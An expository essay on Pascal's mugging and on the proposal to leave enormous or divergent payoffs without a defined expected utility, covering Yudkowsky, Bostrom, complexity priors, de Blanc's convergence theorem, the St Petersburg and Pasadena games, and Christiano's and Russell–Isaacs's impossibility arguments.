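# Pascal's mugging and the proposal to leave enormous payoffs without a defined value

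## The mugger's offer and the decision theory behind it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcome is uncertain. An unarmed stranger asks for a small sum of money. Without offering any proof, he promises a reward, or threatens a harm, so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. By the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, the agent should pay. Hardly anyone would, and philosophers disagree about whether the problem is the rule, the agent's probabilities or the agent's values.

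Yudkowsky (2007) named the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, and left it open. Bostrom (2009) recast it as a three-page dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. One proposed solution is that the reward, or a gamble that contains it, has no defined value, so nobody can complete the expected-value sum that favours paying the mugger.

### Outcomes, gambles and expected utility

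An outcome is a complete way things might turn out, as far as the agent cares. A gamble is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes (some authors write "lottery" or "prospect"), and in this sense most ordinary acts are gambles. A utility function is a rule that gives outcomes numbers, so that better outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability:

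EU = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + … + pₙ × uₙ

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. If she takes the umbrella, she gets 5 whatever the weather, so the expected utility is 5. If she leaves it at home, the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take the umbrella.

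If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. A mugger needs an agent who considers a trillion happy days better than one by an enormous margin, because merely preferring the trillion isn't enough for his offer to work.

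The rule doesn't require the agent to be selfish, since utility may include the welfare of strangers. Contemporary decision theorists usually treat utility as a measure of whatever the agent prefers, whereas Bentham and Mill took it to measure pleasure or happiness.

In standard expected utility theory, every outcome has a real number as its utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out, it follows that no outcome has infinite value and that the agent can compare any two outcomes. There may still be no greatest value. A utility function is unbounded if it lacks an upper limit, a lower limit, or both, and it can be unbounded even if every outcome has a finite utility, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one.

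### Yudkowsky's threat

The original mugger threatens to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people unless he gets five dollars. He claims to have "magic powers from outside the Matrix", meaning that our world is a computer simulation and that he can use the machinery outside it.

The number is in up-arrow notation, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced for very large integers. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Each further arrow repeats the operation before it. With two arrows, 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. That number has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

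The mugger threatens 3^^^^3 people, a number written with four arrows. A sequence can give some sense of its size. The sequence starts with 3, and each new term is a tower of threes as high as the previous term. The second term is 7,625,597,484,987 and the third is already 3^^^3. The mugger's number is the term at position 3^^^3.

Yudkowsky grants that the mugger's story is much less probable than its short English description suggests. It requires that our world is a simulation, that the environment outside can run computations of any finite size, and that the mugger is in touch with an operator there. But even if the probability were a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would give, in his words, "pretty much 3^^^^3". The multiplication removes some millions of digits from a number whose count of digits is too long to write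 down. A preference for simple hypotheses does not help much either, since a few symbols are enough to specify the number.

Yudkowsky worried about how an artificial intelligence would respond to the mugger. A person would dismiss the offer by reflex, but an artificial intelligence that computed the probabilities and chose the action with the highest expected utility would have no such reflex. Its behaviour would depend on whatever small differences remained between the tiny probabilities of outcomes on this scale. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than give the mugger five dollars on these grounds, but he could not formalise the criterion that made him refuse.

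A commenter on the post objected to the point about differences. Typing QWERTYUIOP might set off a catastrophe in some world outside ours, the commenter wrote, but it might as easily prevent one, so the possibilities cancel and nobody need worry about typing. The commenter asked why paying the five dollars should be different. Another replied that the mugger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. This may not hold for a man who opens with an outrageous claim and stands to profit by it. But with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference between the probability that paying saves them and the probability that it kills them would decide the matter, and there is no obvious reason why the two should be exactly equal.

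### Bostrom's dialogue

In Bostrom's version, the victim is a fictional Blaise Pascal, named after the seventeenth-century mathematician. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will bring him double its contents tomorrow. Pascal declines, and he declines again when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents.

Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 1,000. The wallet holds 10 livres, so the tenfold offer gives him a one-in-1,000 chance of 100 livres. If each livre is worth the same to him, that chance is worth a tenth of a livre, and he would have to give up 10 livres for it, so expected utility theory recommends that he refuse, as he does.

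At those odds, any return above a thousandfold would be worth accepting, and the mugger offers two thousandfold. A one-in-1,000 chance of 20,000 livres would be worth 20 livres. But Pascal thinks he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100, and he doubts that the man has so much money. If his credence (his degree of belief, expressed as a probability) that he will be paid is below one in 2,000, he is still right to refuse. The theory has worked well for him so far because his credence falls as the promises grow.

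The mugger then offers happy days of life instead of money. He has heard that Pascal measures utility in happy days, and Pascal confirms that each additional day adds the same utility, with no upper limit. Pascal also applies no discount for delay and has no aversion to risk. The new offer therefore removes a defence he would have had against an offer of more money. As Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738, each extra unit of money adds less utility as a person gets richer, so an immense sum might be worth only a moderate amount of utility.

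He also changes his account of where the reward will come from. He is, he says, an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" and can provide any finite amount of utility by magic. Pascal's doubts about the man's savings no longer apply. He gives the magic powers a credence of one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵. The mugger asks next for the probability that he has the powers and will also use them to deliver on any promise he might make that night, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. (He evidently thinks that a genuine Operator would keep his word about one time in ten.)

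This last question matters a good deal because it gets Pascal to name his credence before he hears the promise. When the offer was 20,000 livres, he heard the sum first and adjusted his credence to it. Now his credence covers every promise, so the mugger can choose any promise he likes.

The arithmetic is short. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the two men call 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, 10¹⁶, at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, is worth one day, so the deal would be exactly fair. The mugger feels generous and promises 1,000 quadrillion days, 10¹⁸, instead. The expected surplus from paying is

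10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 Utils,

or "nearly 100 Utils", as the mugger puts it. Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics, and hands over his wallet.

Being more sceptical would not have helped Pascal. If his credence had been 10⁻³⁰, a promise of 10³² days would have produced the same surplus. For any fixed credence p above zero, the mugger only needs to promise more than 1/p days.

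### What the conclusion rests on

Both versions depend on four premises.

- **A credence above zero.** The agent gives some positive probability to the mugger's doing as he says, and thinks the good result likelier if it pays than if it refuses.
- **A payoff that outweighs the credence.** The mugger can name a payoff so large that, multiplied by the probability that he will deliver that very payoff, it exceeds the value of the wallet.
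- **Value that keeps growing.** More happy days, or more lives, always add value, and the total never levels off below some ceiling. For a threat, the corresponding assumption is that there is no floor.
- **Choice by expected utility.** The agent ranks its options by the sum of utility times probability and takes the one that comes out highest.

It is hard to avoid giving the mugger's claim a positive credence. Under the usual rule for updating probabilities on evidence, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, so a Pascal who began there would have to keep disbelieving even while the mugger performed magic in front of him. Nor does a mugger have to claim magical powers. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* appeals to research on existential risk and to humanity's long-term potential, and a reader may find his claims improbable but not absurd.

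It is less clear than the dialogue suggests that the payoff can outweigh the credence. Pascal gives one figure for all promises, but his earlier answer about the 20,000 livres was more natural. If his credence shrank at least as fast as the number of promised days grew, no offer would work. The premise therefore needs an argument that credences do not shrink that fast.

Bostrom's Pascal accepts that value grows in strict proportion to the number of days, which makes the calculation easy but is more than the argument requires. The mugger remarks that he does not necessarily need Pascal to reject risk aversion and discounting. If each extra day added slightly less value than the one before, the mugger would have to promise more days, but some finite number would be enough as long as the total value had no ceiling. A bounded utility function sets such a ceiling, so there might be no number of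 days that would be enough.

### Why this is not Pascal's wager

The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's argument for trying to believe in God. In the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. Let p be any positive probability that God exists, and f the finite utility of having wagered for God if he does not. Then wagering for God has expected utility ∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞. Wagering against God has finite expected utility, so expected utility favors wagering for God however small p is.

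Several of the best-known objections to this argument depend on its infinite payoff. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that someone who wagers for God on heads and against on tails has an expected utility of ½ × ∞ plus something finite, which is still ∞, so a coin toss does as well as belief. The same is true of someone who goes out for a hamburger, if there is some chance that he will end up wagering for God anyway. This objection doesn't apply to the mugging, because its payoff is finite. If Pascal lets a fair coin decide whether he pays, his expected surplus is 49.5 Utils, half of what he gets by paying outright.

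Rival gods are another difficulty for the wager. If some other deity gives an infinite reward to those who reject the first, both options have infinite expected utility and the rule cannot rank them. Finite payoffs are less likely to tie. Suppose Pascal also gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁷ to a second Operator, who will grant 10¹⁸ happy days to anyone who keeps his wallet. Refusing is then worth 10 Utils and paying is still worth 99. Refusing would have the higher expected utility only if the second credence exceeded the first or fell short of it by less than 10⁻¹⁸, and larger promises would narrow that margin.

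An agent who takes both infinite rewards and infinite punishments seriously may have to evaluate ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, a problem that never arises when subtracting finite numbers. Near the end of Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal tries to escape the mugger's argument by confessing doubts about infinite values, but the mugger replies that his powers are "strictly finite".

### Where undefined values come in

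Considered by itself, the mugger's offer has an expected utility that anyone can calculate. A philosopher who claims that the value is undefined therefore needs a reason other than the arithmetic of infinity, and there are two possible reasons.

The gamble is one thing that may lack a defined value. Every outcome still has a utility, including 10¹⁸ happy days, and utility grows without limit. But a real agent who hears the offer faces many more possibilities than the two the mugger mentions, perhaps infinitely many, and the sum of their utilities, weighted by probability, may not converge. The agent would then have no expected utilities to compare, and so could not choose by expected utility.

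The other response concerns the outcome. The utility function assigns no number to a payoff as large as the mugger's, so the premise about growing value fails because that payoff has no defined value. This differs from putting a ceiling on utility. Under a ceiling, 10¹⁸ happy days do have a utility, but it is too low to justify the price at those odds. Leaving the payoff undefined also does not change Pascal's credence.

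A proposal of either kind must give the agent a reason to keep the wallet, and that reason must still hold when the mugger comes back with a different offer. Eliminating the sum in favour of paying is not enough. The rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility if there is one, so if paying has no expected utility, the rule gives no reason to refuse either. We must also ask how far the proposal disrupts ordinary decisions. If a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ is enough to deprive a gamble of its value, the options of the walker with the umbrella may have no defined value either, since she cannot entirely rule out meeting an Operator on the way.

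## Why the promised payoff can grow faster than its probability shrinks

The mugger cannot persuade an agent whose credence in his promise falls at least as fast as the promised payoff grows. How fast it falls depends on the agent's prior probabilities, and under the best-known formal rule for choosing them, it falls far too slowly to stop him.

### The complexity prior

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing the evidence. A complexity prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions, which gives Occam's razor a precise form. In the version Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, a hypothesis is a computer program that generates the agent's observations. A program L binary digits (bits) long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no program is the beginning of a longer one, the weights add up to at most 1, and the agent can rescale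 them into probabilities.

For most numbers, this prior shrinks about as fast as the number grows, as a sceptic would want. A typical 101-digit number has no pattern, so a program that prints it must contain every digit, at about 3.3 bits each, or about 336 bits in total. The number's weight is then 2⁻³³⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁰¹, which is roughly one divided by the number itself. If a mugger promised that many happy days, the size of the promise and its improbability would roughly cancel.

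But the mugger can choose a number with a short name. The number 10^100 has 101 digits, but it can be written in six characters. At eight bits a character, that is 48 bits, which gives it a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The name 3^^^^3 also has six characters, so it gets the same weight. The mugger can therefore raise his promise from 10^100 to 3^^^^3, which is vastly larger, without lowering its probability. A fifth arrow would add eight bits and divide the weight by 256.

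The second name is short only in a language that already contains the arrows, but defining them takes few bits. In Python, a definition of the arrows and an instruction to compute 3^^^^3 fit into about 65 characters, or 520 bits. The extra bits lower the weight by a factor of less than 10¹⁵⁷, and this reduction applies only once, however many arrows the mugger goes on to use. Switching to another programming language has a similar effect, since it alters the length of every description by at most a fixed number of bits.

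Suppose that describing the rest of the mugger's story (his magic powers, the world outside ours and his honesty) takes another 10,000 bits. With the 48 bits for the number, the whole hypothesis has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰²⁵. A promise of 10¹⁰⁰ happy days is then worth about 10⁻²⁹²⁵ of a day, and the agent can safely ignore it. A promise of 3^^^^3 days has the same weight, but 3^^^^3 is so large that multiplying it by 10⁻³⁰²⁵ makes no noticeable difference.

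Yudkowsky traced the problem to the prior, which depends on a program's length but not on the time or memory it needs. A short program that computes something enormous therefore gets no extra penalty. Some proposed solutions add such a penalty to the prior.

### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that an agent with such a prior is in difficulty even when no mugger is present. Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the mugging with de Blanc and two other people in the summer of 2006.

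In his model the environment is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers. The agent enters a number, which is its action, and gets a number back, which is its observation. It has tried finitely many inputs so far and wants the expected utility of a new one, k:

EU(k) = the sum, over all hypotheses f, of p(f) × U(f(k))

Here p(f) is the probability of hypothesis f, and U(f(k)) is the utility of the output that f gives for k. The theorem has these conditions:

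- The hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results so far. A function is computable if some program returns its value for every input in a finite time.
- Each of those functions has a positive probability. The probabilities themselves need not be computable, but there must be a computable rule that takes the position of a program in a list of all programs and returns a positive lower bound on the probability of the function it computes.
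- Utility is unbounded, and some unbounded computable function never exceeds it in absolute value.

Under these conditions, the sum diverges for every untried input. A bounded utility function always gives a convergent sum, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

With all programs listed in order, let B(x) be the largest output that any program up to position x returns for the input k, leaving out programs that never finish. De Blanc shows that B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. Suppose that some computable function F stayed above B everywhere. A standard result in the theory of computation guarantees a program that finds its own position in the list, p, and outputs F(p). B(p) is the largest output up to position p, so it is at least F(p), which contradicts the supposition. F also cannot stay above B from some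 point on, because adding a large enough constant to F would then put it above B everywhere.

The second step turns programs into hypotheses about the world. For any program that returns a number m for the input k, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that matches every result so far. For untried inputs, this hypothesis returns an output whose utility is at least m in absolute value. Such an output exists because utility is unbounded, and a program can find one by checking outputs one by one.

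This construction is mechanical, so the lower bounds on the probabilities of the new hypotheses shrink at a computable rate, while the utilities grow as fast as B. For infinitely many of these hypotheses, the utility multiplied by the probability is therefore at least 1 in absolute value, and a series with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

These hypotheses play the same role as the mugger's promise. Each describes a world that has looked exactly like ours so far, but in which the agent's next action has an enormously good or bad result. The agent already gives every such world some credence, so nobody has to make the promise.

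*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, and must choose a policy, a rule for how to act given everything it has seen. If utility is unbounded above, in a sense that a program can exploit, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is unbounded below, the expected utility is either −∞ or undefined. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

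A harsher penalty on complexity does not help. In one of de Blanc's examples, the program in position i of the list gets a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, and the agent discards the programs that do not give an output for every input and rescales the rest. If the list runs from short programs to long ones, the millionth program is about twenty bits long, so a complexity prior would give it a weight on the order of one in a million. De Blanc's weighting gives it about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰, and the sums still fail to converge. They also fail to converge under any other penalty that a program could calculate from a hypothesis's position in the list.

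De Blanc acknowledges that the weakest assumption in the 2009 version is that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compares this to assuming that a person cares about his perception of his family and friends but not about them. One possible solution is therefore a utility function that depends on something else, although its sums may also diverge. Another is a utility function that no program can compute. His example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to the length of the shortest program that generates it. This utility has no upper limit, but a simple hypothesis can never bring a large payoff, and expected utilities stay finite. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. He suggests that the simplest approach may be a bounded utility function.

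### The supposed counterexample

By May 2011, a post on the forum LessWrong called *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* had challenged the theorem. The poster had found the proof too difficult to follow to the end, and tried to construct a case that met the theorem's conditions but still had a finite sum.

The example uses a list of possible worlds with probabilities 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, which add up to 1. In world i, no action returns more than 2ⁱ. The utility of an output is the output itself, so utility has no upper limit. World i then contributes at most 3/4ⁱ × 2ⁱ = 3/2ⁱ to the expected utility of any action, and these contributions add up to at most 3.

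Commenters replied that the poster could not choose the worlds, because de Blanc's theorem requires including every computable function that fits the data. The poster answered that anyone who offers a counterexample may pick the case. Then one commenter described a function that the list left out. It agrees with world 4 on every input the agent has tried and returns something different on all the others. The agent's results so far fit this function as well as they fit world 4, so a list that contains one must contain the other. The poster conceded and added a note to the post that the counterexample fails.

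Two further objections also fail. The poster suggested that there are as many functions compatible with a finite set of data as there are real numbers, so they could not all have positive probability. But only the computable functions need positive probability, and there are no more of those than there are whole numbers. Someone else proposed dividing the probability of each hypothesis by its utility, which would make the sum converge. But finding the utility may mean running a program that never finishes, whereas de Blanc's lower bound must return a value for every program on the list.

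The theorem survived, but one commenter who defended it thought it was easy to oversell because it depends on that last requirement. According to another comment, the example would work if the agent could give zero probability to hypotheses that have nothing in their favour except that nobody has refuted them, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except 21 October 2011. De Blanc's mathematics seems sound, and how much it should worry an agent with unbounded utility seems to depend on whether rationality requires a positive credence in every computable hypothesis.

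### Finite, infinite and undefined expectations

De Blanc (2007) calls an expected utility undefined whenever its sum fails to converge. This definition covers two quite different cases, but not the mugging as Bostrom tells it. In Bostrom's version, Pascal weighs a single offer with a finite expected surplus of 99 Utils, and the advice that follows from it troubles people.

The St Petersburg gamble has an infinite expectation. Nicolaus Bernoulli described an early version of it in a letter of 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility, where n is the number of flips. Nover and Hájek (2004) introduced the Pasadena game in *Vexing expectations*. It also ends with the first heads, but the player receives 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. Each contribution in the table is a payoff multiplied by its probability.

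| Flips | Probability | St Petersburg payoff | Contribution | Pasadena payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 1 | −4 | −1/4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 | 32/5 | 1/5 |

In the St Petersburg gamble, each row contributes 1 to the expected value, so the running total goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, eventually passing every finite number. All the terms are positive, so their order doesn't affect the sum. Yet the player is certain to win a finite amount, and three times out of four wins no more than 4 units.

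The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports an argument by Hájek and Nover for regarding the expectation as infinite and not merely missing. It compares the gamble with shortened versions of itself. If the game ends without a prize unless heads comes up within ten flips, it is worth 10 units. With a limit of eleven flips it is worth 11, and so on. The full gamble is at least as good as each of these, so its value is above every finite number. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) also calls an expectation infinite if its sum goes to +∞ or −∞ whatever the order of the terms.

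The Pasadena game has no such value. Added in the order of the flips, its contributions are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

which converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But suppose we take one reward and then two penalties each time:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

This series contains the same terms, each once, but converges to about 0.35, half as much. Alternating two rewards with one penalty gives about 1.04. We can reach any total by reordering the terms, because the rewards alone add up to +∞ and the penalties alone to −∞. To reach 1,000, we add rewards until the total passes 1,000, then penalties until it drops below, then rewards again, and so on. Because the terms shrink towards zero, the total converges to 1,000. Other orders send it to +∞ or −∞.

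A gamble doesn't specify which outcome to count first. Nover and Hájek reject the reply that the order of the flips has a privileged status. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007, online 2022) argues instead that standard decision theory is rightly sensitive to order. It then describes an Alternating St Petersburg Game, in which that defence fails. If the payoffs are 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on, their contributions to the expected value are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and the running total alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. Since the terms never shrink, no order brings them to a finite total.

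De Blanc's sums are more like this last game than the Pasadena game. When utility is unbounded in both directions, infinitely many of his terms are at least 1 and infinitely many are at most −1, so agreeing on an order of summation could not give his agent's options a value, as it might for the Pasadena game.

Other proposals set aside the usual expectation. Kenny Easwaran distinguished a strong expectation from a weak one, where the weak expectation is the number that the average payoff will probably be close to after very many plays. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation but no strong one, and Easwaran argued that the weak one measures the value of a single play. Alexander (2011) disagreed in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, using a modified version of the game whose weak expectation may be a very poor guide to what one play is worth.

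The standard axioms of decision theory also leave the question open. Hájek and Nover (2008) report in *Complex Expectations* that Terrence Fine showed that any finite values for the St Petersburg and Pasadena games are consistent with those axioms. An agent could satisfy the axioms and still value the Pasadena game more highly, even though the St Petersburg game pays at least as much in every outcome.

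### How one such gamble affects every choice

Few people will ever be offered either game, and Richard Jeffrey argued that anyone who offers the St Petersburg gamble is a liar, because he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. This objection is weaker than it looks, since the player always wins a finite amount and the bank needs that amount only after the coin has landed. More importantly, the agent need not believe the offer. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson call the paradox contagious because any credence above zero in the offer is enough to raise it.

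Take the walker with the umbrella, for whom taking it is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. Suppose she gives a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ to the hypothesis that she will find herself playing the St Petersburg gamble if she takes the umbrella. The expected utility of taking it is then

10⁻¹⁶ × (1 + 1 + 1 + …) + (1 − 10⁻¹⁶) × 5

Each term in the bracket now adds only 10⁻¹⁶, so 10 quadrillion of them add up to one unit. But there are infinitely many terms, so the total is still infinite. If she gives the same hypothesis any positive credence conditional on leaving the umbrella at home, that option also has infinite expected utility. The two options then tie, and the difference between 5 and 4 no longer affects the comparison. They would tie even if one option made the gamble a million times more likely than the other did.

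If we replace the St Petersburg gamble with the Pasadena game, the expected utility of each option is undefined. Multiplying every term by 10⁻¹⁶ does not determine the order of summation, so we can still rearrange the terms to make the total 5, 4, or minus a trillion. The expected utility is also undefined if the walker gives some credence to a St Petersburg gamble and some to its mirror image, in which every prize is a loss, because the total is then ∞ − ∞.

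She could escape by giving such gambles a credence of exactly zero on every option, but a complexity prior does not allow that. A few lines of code can describe either game, so the prior gives positive weight to worlds in which she plays it.

The mugger's finite offer doesn't spread in this way. Suppose the walker thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that an Operator will give her 10¹⁸ happy days, whether or not she takes the umbrella. This adds 100 units to the expected value of each option, and taking the umbrella is still better by almost exactly 1 unit. A finite payoff, however large, influences her decision only if one option makes it more likely than the other does.

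### Why the mugging and the divergence are separate problems

Tarsney lists two problems separately among the difficulties for expected utility. One is that some gambles over finite payoffs have infinite or undefined expectations. The other is that expected utility requires an agent to prefer a minuscule chance of an astronomical finite payoff to a modest payoff that is certain. He considers the second problem more straightforward in theory but particularly important in practice, because people who want to do good with their careers or donations face choices of roughly that form.

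Pascal's mugging and divergent expected utilities both arise when payoffs can grow faster than their probabilities shrink, but an agent can have either problem without the other. An agent who considers only two possibilities, that the mugger will pay and that he won't, has finite expected utilities and still hands over the wallet. A ceiling on utility may not prevent this. If happy days stop adding value only at 10³⁰, every expected utility converges, as de Blanc's theorem says it must for a bounded utility function, but an agent with Pascal's credence of 10⁻¹⁶ would still pay for a promise of 10¹⁸ days. Integrability, the requirement that the absolute value of utility have a finite expectation, also ensures convergence without making the mugger's offer less attractive.

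If a philosopher proved that the mugger's promise is no evidence for what he promises, the enormous payoff would be exactly as likely whether the agent paid or refused, so the promise would give the agent no reason to pay. But the agent would still give some credence to all the other computable worlds that fit its experience, and de Blanc's sums over those worlds diverge.

The mugger's calculation fails for an agent in that position, because paying does not have a higher expected utility than refusing if both expected utilities are undefined or both are +∞. But the calculation the walker used to decide to take her umbrella fails too.

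## Leaving some gambles without a value

If a slight chance of a St Petersburg gamble can cancel the walker's reason for taking her umbrella, she might respond by refusing to assign a value to such gambles. Expected utility would then cover only some gambles, though utility could still grow without limit among them. A rule that also ranked the excluded gambles would be more satisfying, but several impossibility results show that any such rule breaks principles that most decision theorists would be reluctant to give up. These results are the main reason for excluding the gambles.

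### A gamble better than itself

The computer scientist Paul Christiano published one of these results in 2022. He doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that it can compare every pair of gambles. He proves that three conditions on its preferences conflict:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline outcome and an endless sequence of better ones, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent would rather have an even chance of the next outcome or the baseline than the present outcome for certain.
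- Dominance: improving every prize in a gamble, while leaving the probabilities alone, makes the gamble better. The prizes may themselves be gambles, and there may be infinitely many of them.

Suppose an agent values extra happy days in proportion to their number, and take the sequence 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. An even chance of 3 days or none is worth 1.5 days to this agent, so it prefers that chance to one day for certain. It likewise prefers an even chance of 9 days or none to 3 days for certain, and an even chance of 1 day or none to no days at all. Write [n] for n extra days for certain, and consider the gamble

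G = 1/2 [0] + 1/4 [1] + 1/8 [3] + 1/16 [9] + …

Now replace each outcome with the even chance that the agent prefers to it:

1/2 (1/2 [0] + 1/2 [1]) + 1/4 (1/2 [0] + 1/2 [3]) + 1/8 (1/2 [0] + 1/2 [9]) + …

Every prize has improved, so by dominance this gamble is better than G. But multiplying out the probabilities gives a 1/4 chance of 1 day, a 1/8 chance of 3 days, a 1/16 chance of 9 days and so on. The chances of no days are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1/2. These are the same chances as in G, so the improved gamble is G itself. The agent therefore prefers G to G, which violates antisymmetry.

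Christiano's proof rearranges an infinite series, which is safe because he adds up only probabilities. These are never negative and add up to 1, so their order doesn't affect the total. One reader objected that rearranging a series is unsafe if it diverges, but this would be a problem only if Christiano were adding up utilities. Measuring utility with some exotic kind of infinite number doesn't avoid the proof's conclusion, because the proof doesn't use numbers for utility.

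An agent can avoid the problem by treating all gambles with infinite expected utility as equally good, or as impossible to compare, but it then has to give up dominance. Christiano illustrates this with two gambles. The first gives a 99% chance of playing the St Petersburg game and a 1% chance of a billion years of torture. The second swaps the two probabilities. A finite amount of torture doesn't reduce an infinite expectation, so the agent has no preference between them.

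### When outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well

If there is also no limit to how bad outcomes can be, Christiano needs only transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C) and a much weaker form of dominance to derive the conflict. This form of dominance says that a gamble is at least as good as a given outcome if all its prizes are, and at most as good if all its prizes are. He proves that no preferences over all gambles satisfy both principles if, for every good outcome, there is a bad one twice as far from the point of comparison, and for every bad outcome, there is a good one twice as far from it.

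The problem appears in a gamble that gives 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Positive numbers are happy days, and negative numbers are days of misery, each as bad as a happy day is good. If we pair 1 with −2, 7 with −14, 31 with −62 and so on, the loss in each pair is twice as large as the gain and half as likely. Every pair is therefore worth exactly 0, so the whole gamble should be no better than 0.

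But we can also set the first outcome aside and pair −2 with 7, −14 with 31, and so on. If the gamble ends in the pair of −2 and 7, the agent has a two-thirds chance of −2 and a one-third chance of 7, an average of 1. Every later pair also averages 1, and the outcome we set aside is 1. So the whole gamble should be at least as good as 1. By transitivity, the agent has to rank 0 at least as high as 1.

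A commenter thought Christiano was asking too much of an odd case, since every theory gives strange results for the St Petersburg gamble. He suggested that the right repair might be to exclude from the dominance principle any gamble worth more than every one of its possible payoffs. Christiano answered that this second result was an inconsistency, not just a strange verdict. If mixing several gambles, each better than some outcome, can produce a gamble worse than that outcome, he would no longer call the agent's numbers utilities. He allowed that an unbounded utility function might describe someone's preferences in a more limited range of situations. Restricting the domain is an attempt to specify those situations.

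### The ticket with no fair price

The trouble also appears in buying and selling. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine Lin, who values every dollar equally, however many she has. To her, a St Petersburg ticket is worth more than any finite sum of money, because it is better than every shortened version of the game. But it is worth less than something she values above every finite sum, such as a priceless artwork or true love. The ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum, so she would do better to keep the artwork than to trade it for the ticket.

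So nothing that Lin could give up for certain is a fair exchange for the ticket. Inventing new numbers for its utility won't help, because if the ticket had a utility of any kind, we could imagine an outcome certain to have exactly that utility, and the ticket would still have to be better or worse than that outcome.

Although the ticket has no fair value for Lin, she can still rank it above every finite sum and below the artwork. Russell and Isaacs object to what happens when she acts on this ranking.

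Suppose she owns ticket A. A stranger across town offers her ticket B and $100 in exchange for it. Ticket B is for an identical game with a different coin. The trip costs $50, so the exchange would leave her with ticket B and $50. She prefers that to ticket A, so she sets out. (If she didn't, she would have to prefer ticket A and $50 to ticket B, and the same example would work with the tickets swapped.) When she arrives, she learns that coin B has already landed heads for the first time on the fourth flip, so ticket B pays $16. The exchange is now worth $116 to her, but ticket A is worth more than any finite sum, so she keeps ticket A and goes home $50 poorer.

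Any other result would also have sent her home, because ticket B always pays a finite sum. Her strategy was certain to turn out worse than staying where she was.

Lin can lose money even if she plans ahead. In another version of the story, the stranger will visit her, tell her what ticket A pays, and offer her ticket B in return for ticket A and $100. She can pay $50 to keep him away. She knows that she would accept the exchange whatever he told her, since ticket A would turn out to pay a finite sum. But for now she thinks ticket B minus $100 is worse than ticket A minus $50, so she pays to avoid the information. She could have let him come, refused the exchange and kept her $50.

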